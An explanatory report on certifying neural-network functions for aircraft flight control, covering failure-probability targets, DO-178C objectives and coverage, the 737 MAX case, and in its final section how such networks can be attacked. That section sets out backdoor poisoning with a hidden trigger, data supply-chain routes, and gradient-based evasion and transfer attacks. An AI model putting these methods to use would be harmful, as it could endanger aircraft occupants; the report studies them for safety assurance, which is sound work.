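# Verifying that flight-control AI can withstand attack and failure, and how long the proof would take

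## What must be shown before learned software may help fly an aircraft

In aircraft certification, a public authority examines an aircraft design and decides whether it is safe enough to fly. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation rules governs the certification of new types, and Part 25 sets the airworthiness standards for large ("transport-category") aeroplanes (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). Both authorities place the burden of proof on the applicant, usually the manufacturer. An authority often publishes a means of compliance, which is a method it accepts for showing that a design meets a rule.

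Nearly all the software that has passed through this process is code that programmers wrote line by line. Engineers create some newer functions by fitting them to data instead.

### Neural networks and the functions they could perform

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, that a training program fits to data. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. Starting from arbitrary weights, the program compares the network's output with the right answer for each example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole data set many times. Engineers hope the trained network will also give the right output for inputs that were not in the training data. In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe notes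 that many networks have thousands of nodes in more than a hundred layers, which makes them opaque.

For certification, an engineer can trace each piece of a conventional program to the requirement it serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that nobody can do the same for a neural network's thousands of weights. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. An authority can examine a fixed network once and then each update before release. A network that changes in flight has no single version to examine, and the FAA treats that case as a research topic.

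Learned software could do several jobs in an aircraft. In perception, a network uses sensor data to estimate something outside the aircraft, such as the position of a runway or another plane. In manoeuvre choice, the software issues an instruction such as "climb" or "turn left". Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives both vertical and horizontal guidance. In direct control, the software moves the control surfaces or sets the thrust many times a second.

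Engineers often train direct controllers by reinforcement learning, usually in simulation. The controller tries an action, a formula scores the result, and the training program adjusts the controller's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Goodloe uses "reinforcement learning" for learning that continues during operation, but engineers can also finish the training in a simulator and freeze the weights before the controller flies.

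The example used throughout is an airliner with a forward-looking camera and a neural network that locates the runway in each image. Conventional software uses the runway's position in the image to calculate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and above or below the glide path, the sloping line down to the touchdown point. The autopilot then steers to bring both distances to zero. Although the network only locates the runway, an error in its output changes where the aircraft flies. The example is hypothetical but close to a real plan. Daedalean, a Swiss developer of aviation AI, once published a roadmap that planned visual landing guidance as a pilot's aid in 2023 and direct control of the aircraft for emergency landings in 2024.

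### Verification and validation

The FAA expects both verification, which means showing that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation, which means showing that those requirements are the right ones for safe operation.

The runway network might be required to estimate the position of the centreline to within five metres, in daylight and on any paved runway. To verify the network, engineers show that it meets this requirement. To validate the requirement, they show that five metres is close enough for a safe landing and that "daylight" and "paved" describe the conditions in which airlines will use the system. A network could pass verification and still steer an aircraft off the runway if an error of five metres is too large for a safe landing.

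Goodloe argues that the whole practice depends on what he calls actionable specifications, which are statements of correct behaviour precise enough to check. Engineers can write one for collision avoidance because they already know how to build such systems by conventional means. Perception is harder to specify. Surveyors can measure where a runway is, so engineers can check the network's answer for any one image, but they have no exact description of all the images that count as showing a paved runway in daylight. They have to use a large collection of examples instead, and nobody can be sure that it is complete.

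### Failure conditions and their targets

How much proof an authority requires depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the main American guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, grades failure conditions by severity in five classes. The FAA has harmonised the classes and their probabilities with EASA's.

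| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too burdened to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
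| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The probabilities are hourly averages, which analysts normally calculate by dividing the chance that the condition arises during a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore allows a chance of 2 × 10⁻⁹ over a two-hour flight. The runway network works only on final approach, so the whole allowance applies to the last few minutes, which permits one catastrophic error in 500 million landings.

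The same network can produce failure conditions of different classes. If it stops giving an answer well above the ground and a warning sounds, the pilots can break off the approach, and the effect might be major or less severe. If, in fog and seconds before touchdown, it places the runway thirty metres too far left and no warning sounds, the effect could well be catastrophic. In 1988 the FAA listed automatic landing among the functions with the potential for major or catastrophic failure conditions. The worst credible effect also determines the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for how rigorously the developer must work.

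In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. An aircraft therefore could not rely solely on one camera feeding one network to prevent a crash.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Automatic landing helped bring probability into the rules. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, recounts that the landing systems of the early 1960s had so many interconnections that the older, prescriptive rules no longer suited them. Concorde's even more complex systems added to the pressure to change them.

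The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ to the British authority's work on Concorde. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such accidents should be rarer than one in ten million hours:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This is a limit for all the systems of an aircraft together, and that made it awkward to use. In *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, the regulators pointed out that nobody can tell whether a design meets such a limit before analysing every system on board. The British authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

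10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Vincent starts from a different figure, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, so a target of one per ten million required an improvement, whereas on the FAA's figures it only required new aircraft to be no worse than old ones. The disagreement matters less than it seems, since both versions use round assumptions for the one-tenth share and the hundred conditions.

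The computer scientist John Rushby, quoted on the blog leepike, explains the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour using the life of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and none is to occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. But a hundred conditions exactly at that limit would produce, on average, one catastrophe in those 10⁷ hours, and the chance of none would be only about 37 per cent. A type with thousands of aircraft flies far more than 10⁷ hours.

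The FAA keeps the old values because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service, which it attributes to the numbers, redundancy and engineering judgement together. It does not present the 10⁻⁹ figure as a prediction of accidents, and it will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

### Broken parts, design errors and attackers

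The FAA restricts its probability figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable". Random hardware failure fits that description well. Engineers cannot predict when a particular camera or memory chip will fail, but they can count failures across thousands of them to obtain a rate, then multiply the figures for separate failures. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with a probability of one in a thousand, and a second part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Each factor is large enough to measure, so nobody has to observe an aircraft for a billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Where an applicant cannot show independence, the FAA counts the failures as one.

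A design error is present in every copy of the software from the first day, so a second, identical computer would have the same error. The software fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the error, so its failure rate depends on how often the aircraft encounters that input. Suppose that the runway network's training data contained no snow. An airline that flies only around the Gulf might never notice a problem, while one in northern Norway would have trouble every winter with the same software. Each airline would have its own failure rate, which would depend on its routes as much as on the software.

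The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) called it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development. The agency therefore excluded software from its probability methods and relied on disciplined development instead. The current guidance still separates errors from failures, and where exhaustive testing is impractical, applicants may use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes. Much of that work relies on tracing software to requirements, which a neural network prevents. The FAA's AI roadmap adds that engineers may not even be able to identify the ways a learned function can misbehave, and without such a list they cannot complete the usual analysis of failure modes.

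Deliberate attacks are the hardest hazard to express as a failure rate. The guidance on system safety covers external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of these events excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". One such attack uses an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. The right pattern of altered pixels might never occur by chance in the history of aviation, but an attacker may be able to produce it on purpose. An attacker can also wait for fog, or for a night when another system is out of service, and so combine events that the safety analysis had treated as independent. Analysts could still estimate the probability of an attack, but the estimate would rest on guesses about people's motives and skills, and it could be out of date as soon as someone published a new method.

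### What authorities have approved by late 2026

According to the pilots' association AOPA, no authority had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation as of October 2025. The system closest to approval was Daedalean's, which uses a camera to spot other aircraft. The company applied for approval in December 2021 and once expected it in 2023. AIN (2025) reported that by June 2025 the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and that certification was due by the end of that year. It is unclear whether the system has since been certified. Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that Destinus had bought Daedalean and that the civil work would continue. The developers aim for DAL C, the level for major failure conditions, so certification would still fall well short of what the runway example requires.

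Collision avoidance is a partial exception. The FAA states that the standards for ACAS X, the successor to today's airborne collision-avoidance system, already use risk models developed through machine learning. However, a standard does not amount to approval of a particular product.

Three other developments reported in 2026 do not amount to approval of learned flight control. The FAA and EASA certified a Garmin system that lands a turboprop automatically (AirPro News, *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026), but automatic landing is decades older than neural networks in the cockpit and does not require them. New Zealand approved the American company Merlin as a design organisation (AirPro News, *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate*, 2026), but that approval does not cover its autonomous flight system. Dassault has flown two AI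 algorithms in the cockpit of its Rafale fighter, with service planned for the 2030s (AirPro News, *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter*, 2026). Those were military test flights, which are no evidence of civil certification.

*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) reports that more than a dozen companies are working on AI products for the cockpit. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a September EASA conference where the cockpit system among the finalists for an award was one that helps pilots compare options and leaves the decision to them. EASA (2026) expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Its general rules for AI are still proposals, so applicants have to settle the method with regulators project by project, through issue papers at the FAA and special conditions at EASA.

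## How certification authorities approve aircraft software

Authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and they approve software only as part of a particular function in a particular design. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that they do this because many hazardous situations arise when systems that seemed separate affect one another. In one incident, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, to retract during take-off. An examiner who looked at either system alone could easily have missed the danger.

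Approval starts with the whole aircraft and works down to the code. Engineers follow ARP4754B for developing aircraft and systems, ARP4761A for assessing safety, DO-178C for writing software and DO-254 for designing electronic hardware. Industry committees that include officials write these documents, which are not law but are accepted by authorities. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) as a means of compliance if the applicant satisfies every objective for the software's level. An applicant may propose another method, but must persuade the authority that it serves the same purpose.

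### From a hazard to an assurance level

Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. A function can fail by stopping, working incorrectly or operating when it shouldn't. Rushby notes that incorrect or unwanted operation is often more serious than losing the function, as it is for the runway network.

ARP4761A describes several methods for the next step. In a fault tree, analysts start from a dangerous event and work back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each part and trace what would happen if it failed. They also look for common causes, such as a fire or the failure of a shared power supply, that could make several supposedly independent parts fail at once.

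A function's worst failure condition determines its design assurance level. Engineers then assign a level to each hardware and software item that performs the function, taking account of any redundancy in the design. The runway network would need Level A if the autopilot followed it without any other check, but the applicant could argue for a lower level if an independent system could catch a wrong position in time.

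Analysts do not assign software a failure rate. Instead, they assume that developing it to the assigned level gives enough confidence that a design error will not cause the hazard, as AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) explains. AVSI is an aerospace research consortium with members from Boeing, Airbus, the FAA and NASA.

### Plans, requirements, code and tests

Under DO-178C, the developer first writes plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Configuration management means controlling every version of every document and file, so that the program that flies is the one the developer tested.

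The developer then turns the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, which state what the program must do. Designers use these to produce an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the aircraft's computer. Designers sometimes have to add a "derived" requirement that does not come from any system requirement. They send it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

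Reviewers check the product of each step before the next one relies on it. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for the high-level requirements alone. Reviewers must confirm that these requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, are accurate and consistent, are verifiable, suit the target computer, and follow the project's standards, and that the algorithms are accurate.

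Testers derive their tests from the requirements rather than from the code. Testers who worked from the code would tend to accept whatever the program did as correct, and could not discover that a programmer had left out a requirement. The tests include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones.

Officials or their delegates audit the work at several stages. The FAA delegates much of this auditing to Designated Engineering Representatives, specialists it approves but manufacturers employ. Rushby sees a case for this arrangement because the representatives know the system better than an outsider would. He worries more about outsourced projects, where the representative may be an external consultant without that knowledge.

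### The objectives and who must check them

The levels differ in how many objectives they have and in who must check them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists 71 DO-178C objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. Level E has none. Brosgol and Comar's *DO-178C* (2010) breaks down the 66 objectives of the previous edition, DO-178B, by type of work. The numbers in brackets show how many objectives someone other than the developer must verify.

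| Type of work (DO-178B) | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Development | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Checking the requirements | 7 (3) | 7 (3) | 6 | 3 |
| Checking the design | 13 (6) | 13 (3) | 9 | 1 |
| Checking the code and its integration | 7 (3) | 7 (1) | 6 | 0 |
| Testing | 5 (2) | 5 (1) | 5 | 3 |
| Checking the tests and their coverage | 8 (8) | 7 (3) | 6 | 1 |
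| Configuration management | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Dealing with the authority | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 66 (25) | 65 (14) | 57 (2) | 28 (2) |

Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 33 DO-178C objectives that must be met with independence at Level A, 21 at Level B, 8 at Level C and 5 at Level D. Other counts put the Level A figure at 30. By either figure, independence accounts for most of the difference between Levels A and B, because Level A adds only two objectives to Level B's total.

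According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, another vendor's paper, verification is independent if a different person does the checking, or in some cases a suitable tool. That person can work for the same company. This is meant to prevent one person's misreading of a requirement from shaping both the code and the test, so the programmer who writes a piece of code should not write its low-level tests.

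### Traceability and structural coverage

Developers keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An auditor can follow these links from a requirement to see whether it was implemented and tested, or from a line of code to see which requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement might do something nobody intended.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. If the tests miss a line, the developer has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may be dead code that should be removed.

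*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes three measures of test coverage, which apply at different levels. Levels A to C require statement coverage, meaning that the tests run every statement at least once. Levels A and B require decision coverage, meaning that every decision comes out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

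Suppose that a conventional routine decides whether to pass the camera's runway position to the autopilot. It uses three conditions:

- A: the network reports high confidence.
- B: the position agrees with satellite navigation.
- C: the position agrees with the airport's radio beam.

The requirement is to use the position if A is true and at least one of B and C is true, or "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

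| Test | A | B | C | Use the position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full decision coverage. If the programmer had forgotten the radio beam and written "A and B", the program would pass both tests but fail test 4.

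MC/DC can miss mistakes. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". The program would still pass all four tests with 100 per cent coverage. In flight, however, it would use the camera's position whenever the radio beam agreed, even if the network's confidence was low. A tester could find the mistake, and keep full coverage, by replacing test 2 with one in which only C is true.

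With three conditions, testers could run all eight combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues cite Level A software containing decisions with 36 or more conditions. Testing all 2³⁶ combinations of 36 conditions, about 69 billion, would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. MC/DC normally needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so 37 tests might be enough.

Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC can serve: making the tests thorough, exposing code that no requirement explains, and forcing developers to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from vague ones would not reach every branch of the code. DO-178B did not spell out these purposes, so an applicant who wanted to replace MC/DC with another method might satisfy one and overlook the others.

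### Why full coverage reveals so little about a neural network

The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. For each node in a layer, the program multiplies the inputs by the node's weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The only decision in this calculation has a single condition, which is whether the total is below zero.

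One photograph of a runway produces a huge number of these totals, some negative and some positive, so the program runs every statement and takes the decision both ways while processing it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, confirms that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

The network's behaviour depends on its trained weights, which the program reads as data, so code coverage does not measure whether the weights are right. If an engineer replaced all of them with random numbers, the network would no longer be able to find a runway, but the code would be the same and one input image would still cover it.

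A stricter measure might count the different patterns of zero and nonzero outputs across the nodes. AVSI describes a collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden nodes, the nodes between its inputs and outputs. With two states per node, the network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test. Researchers have proposed requiring only that tests activate every node at least once. Goodloe considers this simple to achieve but not very meaningful, since a node can be active for one image and contribute to a wrong answer for the next.

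### Qualified tools and mathematical proof

DO-178C has companion documents for tools and for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the work it replaces. Developers have to do much more to qualify a tool that produces part of the product, such as a compiler, because it can put an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a faulty coverage analyser can only fail to reveal one. Rushby notes that developers usually leave the compiler unqualified and test its output extensively instead. DO-178C also introduced an intermediate class for tools that check the software and whose results developers use to justify skipping other work.

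The program that trains a neural network resembles a compiler more than a coverage analyser because it produces the network's weights. Engineers could qualify this program to show that it performs the specified calculations correctly, but they would still not know whether the weights suit snow-covered runways if the training data contained none.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement, allows proof to replace some reviews and tests. Engineers had used formal methods on aircraft software before, but DO-178B often explicitly required a "test", which made it hard to get credit for a proof. According to Rushby, the supplement's two main conditions are that the mathematical model must be a conservative representation of the software and the method of analysis must be sound. A sound method may raise false alarms but will not miss a violation of the property. For the decision above, a proof covering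 all eight combinations would reveal the misplaced brackets. Engineers could state that property exactly, but they cannot do so for the recognition of a runway.

### Why the process does not produce a failure rate

System safety targets are probabilities, but the DO-178C objectives concern correctness. At higher levels, developers do more checking, and do it more independently, but this doesn't produce a number of failures per hour. Tables such as the one from Rapita Systems list 10⁻⁹ beside Level A, but that figure is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and nobody has measured it for the software. Rushby explains in *Scientific Certification* that because developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, they show "how hard we've tried".

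Rushby and other researchers have offered a way to connect the two. They treat the process as a source of evidence that the software may be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it operates. Perfection in this sense is more than correctness. A program is correct if it meets its written requirements, but it is perfect only if it also does what the requirements should have specified. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability that it is. The chance of failure is then limited as follows:

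P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

The formula has no term for perfect software because perfect software does not fail. Industries use it differently. Nuclear regulators assume that a reactor's protection software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1. They then require enough random tests to show that the second factor is below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1, so the whole argument depends on how unlikely the software is to be imperfect.

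*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) shows why it can be useful to estimate the probability that software is perfect. For an assessor to be 99 per cent confident that a system will survive 100 uses without failing, its probability of failure per use must be about 10⁻⁴. For 10,000 uses, it must be about 10⁻⁶. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the system is perfect can make the same claim for any number of uses. The researchers also calculate how failure-free tests should change that confidence.

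The idea suits software simple enough for its designers to have had a real chance of getting everything right, but it does not suit the runway network. Once engineers see the network misplace some runways in test images, they know it is imperfect, so the first factor is 1. They then have to show that its dangerous errors are rare enough, or that another part of the aircraft will stop those errors from causing harm.

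Even for conventional software, Rushby does not believe that the process achieves a probability of imperfection near 10⁻⁹. Software has contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He estimates that recent software may fail at a rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive testing that developers do not claim credit for under DO-178B. If that testing alone reduces the second factor to 10⁻³, DO-178B at Level A might achieve a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴. These figures are rough, and Rushby admits that his formula simplifies the full mathematics.

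Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on how many defects remain in software at any level, or on the value of any single objective. The only direct comparison Daniels offers is by Andy German, who used static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. This result does not support the idea that Level A software fails a hundred times less often than Level B software. But static analysis finds only some kinds of error, so the extra work at Level A may still be useful.

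Others objected to the approach itself. During the revision of DO-178B, the software engineer Martyn Thomas argued that the link between a development process and the properties of its product was too weak to justify confidence in safety. He wanted a mathematical argument about the delivered system. According to Brosgol and Comar, the committee preferred modest changes because DO-178B worked and no software certified to Level A had caused a death in commercial aviation.

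### The service record and the Boeing 737 MAX

More than 22,000 certified jets were in service in 2014, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any of them in passenger service to software failure. Daniels, who shares some of the critics' concerns, calls this record comforting and surprising. It is strong evidence that the whole system of development, oversight and operation works, but weaker evidence for a particular failure rate. Zhao and colleagues report that the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours each. That is roughly 150 million hours in total, so even a perfect record for one of the aircraft's programs could not establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

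It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to DO-178B. Rushby also points to careful accident investigation, experienced companies and the slow pace of change between generations of aircraft. Daniels adds that pilots have sometimes prevented accidents. When a unit that supplies speed and attitude data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Pilots would have far less time to take over if the runway network failed in fog just before touchdown.

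The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. Daniels notes that in most computer-related incidents the software did exactly what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. One example is the Lufthansa A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Such an event does not count as a failure of the software to meet its requirements, even though it can harm passengers.

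The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crews lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

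MCAS did what its requirements specified. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise it and react quickly. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited dependence on one sensor. More thorough coverage testing would not have helped, because the testers would have taken the expected results from the same requirements.

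Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the crashes typical but egregious. They find no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its specification. They attribute all the failures to validation, where engineers decide whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Standard verification methods are slow and expensive, but they work. Hazard analysis remains difficult and depends on human skill.

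For the runway network, engineers still have to foresee the hazards, including how quickly a pilot would notice that the aircraft was heading for the wrong place. They would also lose much of the traceability and coverage on which successful verification has relied. Daniels warned that if nobody knows why DO-178B works, the industry could stop doing something that matters. An applicant who drops those methods when certifying a neural network takes that risk, unless they replace them with something of equal value.

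### The gaps that the standards committee listed in 2021

In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. On 30 April 2021 it published a "statement of concerns", which SAE numbers AIR6988 and EUROCAE numbers ER-022. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) is a gap analysis: the committee compared the existing standards with the way engineers develop machine learning, and listed what a future means of compliance would have to address. It concluded that the existing standards were not adequate. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its main concerns:

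- **Development assurance.** The existing system, software and hardware standards do not deal with specifications made of data or with the uncertainty that statistical methods introduce.
- **Requirements and traceability.** When examples define a function, engineers struggle to write down its requirements, trace them and describe the design explicitly.
- **Training data.** The data may be incomplete, incorrect or unrepresentative, and any gap can lead to behaviour that nobody intended.
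- **Unintended behaviour.** Engineers find it harder to predict and detect with conventional checks.
- **Explainability.** Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.
- **Integration.** Conventional systems have to cope with the uncertain output of a learned one, which affects safety analysis, monitoring and the recording of data.

These concerns may not require new laws. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) expects the European regulations to stay as they are for networks that finish learning before they enter service. Those regulations already require equipment to perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. No standard yet explains how to show that a learned component meets this requirement, but the joint committee has been drafting one as ED-324 and ARP6983.

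AVSI, which had examined the same problem a year earlier, considered the existing software guidance necessary but insufficient. The program that runs a network still needs DO-178C, even if the network's weights need something more. AVSI also found that the problem affects the design of the whole aircraft. Manufacturers often run the same software on several computers so that a function survives a hardware failure, and they can justify this because they trust the software to be correct. Without the same trust in a runway network, they could not justify running copies of it on several computers.

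## How learned flight functions can be attacked

The standards for aircraft software exist mainly to catch mistakes, but an attacker searches for inputs that make the software fail. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish natural robustness, a model's ability to cope with noise and unfamiliar conditions, from adversarial robustness, its resistance to deliberately altered inputs. The runway network needs natural robustness to handle unexpected snow and adversarial robustness to handle a pattern painted to mislead its camera.

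An attacker could reach the network through its training data, the signals the aircraft's sensors receive, repeated queries to a copy of the network, or the file that stores its weights.

### Training data and suppliers

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data so that the network learns a fault. One kind plants a "backdoor", also called a Trojan. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and mislabels them, so the network learns to associate the trigger with the wrong answer. The network still works normally when the trigger is absent, so tests on ordinary images don't reveal the backdoor.

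Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tested a Trojan attack on a network that recognises landing pads for drones. They filmed pads from the air, extracted more than 5,000 images and used 60 per cent for training. They put a small chessboard pattern in 30 per cent of the training images. The trained network classified 96.4 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 73.3 per cent of images with the pattern.

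The mechanism therefore works on landing images, but this attack would be hard to hide. The researchers altered roughly 900 of about 3,000 training images, and a reviewer checking them would probably notice the chessboards. Even with that many altered images, the network gave the right answer for nearly three quarters of the images containing the trigger. The test used stored images, so it does not show what a drone would have done as the pad grew larger in its camera view.

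A poisoner needs access to the data or to somebody who supplies it. An aviation company might buy images, pay another firm to label them or generate them in a simulator. Developers also often adapt a network that someone else has trained on other pictures. Ahmari and colleagues did this, and Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, built a runway detector on a network trained with pictures of roads. The weights of such a network could already contain a backdoor. Li and colleagues used federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared network without showing each other their data. They warn that an outsider could insert poisoned images at any one of the organisations.

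A backdoor, like any other design error, would be in every copy of the runway network, but the attacker would still have to put the trigger where the camera could see it. The Aerospace Industries Association's cybersecurity committee warned in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) that industry guidance offered no protection against poisoned data.

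### Evasion as a search for the worst change

In an evasion attack, the network stays exactly as its developer left it and the attacker manipulates its input. Let x be a camera image, y the runway's true position in it and f the network. The attacker looks for the change d that makes the error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over every d in the set D

L measures how wrong the output is, and D is the set of changes the attacker can make. For a digital attack, D might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most two brightness steps out of 255. For a printed pattern, D contains only changes inside one patch, in colours a printer can reproduce.

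The attacker can also search for the input change that brings the output closest to a chosen wrong answer, such as a runway thirty metres to the left of the real one. This would be more dangerous than making the system miss the runway, which can set off a warning.

To find changes to an image that increase a network's error, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which lists how much the error would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. A network is a long chain of simple calculations, and one pass backwards through the chain gives the gradient. Training programs use the same method to adjust the weights. Calculating the gradient takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, however many pixels there are, whereas nobody could try every possible change to an image of a million pixels. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases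 the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

A made-up example shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose that brightening any one pixel by one step moves the calculated position of the aircraft by a hundredth of a millimetre, to the left for some pixels and to the right for others. An attacker who changes a million pixels by two steps each, always in the harmful direction, moves the position by twenty metres:

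1,000,000 × 2 × 0.00001 m = 20 m

Random noise of the same strength would typically cause an error of about two centimetres, because most of the shifts would cancel out. Real networks do not respond so evenly, but a network can pass thousands of tests with noisy images and still fail when someone coordinates the noise. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that no change of a given size will cause a failure, which random testing cannot do.

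An attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the gradient. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of patterns that hide cars from an overhead camera, therefore considers two kinds of attacker. A "defense-aware" attacker has the weights, knows the network's defenses and designs the pattern to defeat them. A "transfer" attacker knows nothing about the defenses and hopes that a pattern designed on another network will still work.

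### Why attacks often transfer

Attackers can often reasonably hope that an image change that misleads one network will also mislead another. Networks trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, such as the contrast between tarmac and grass, so their gradients for a given image point in partly similar directions. This only partly explains why attacks transfer, and attackers cannot reliably predict which changes will.

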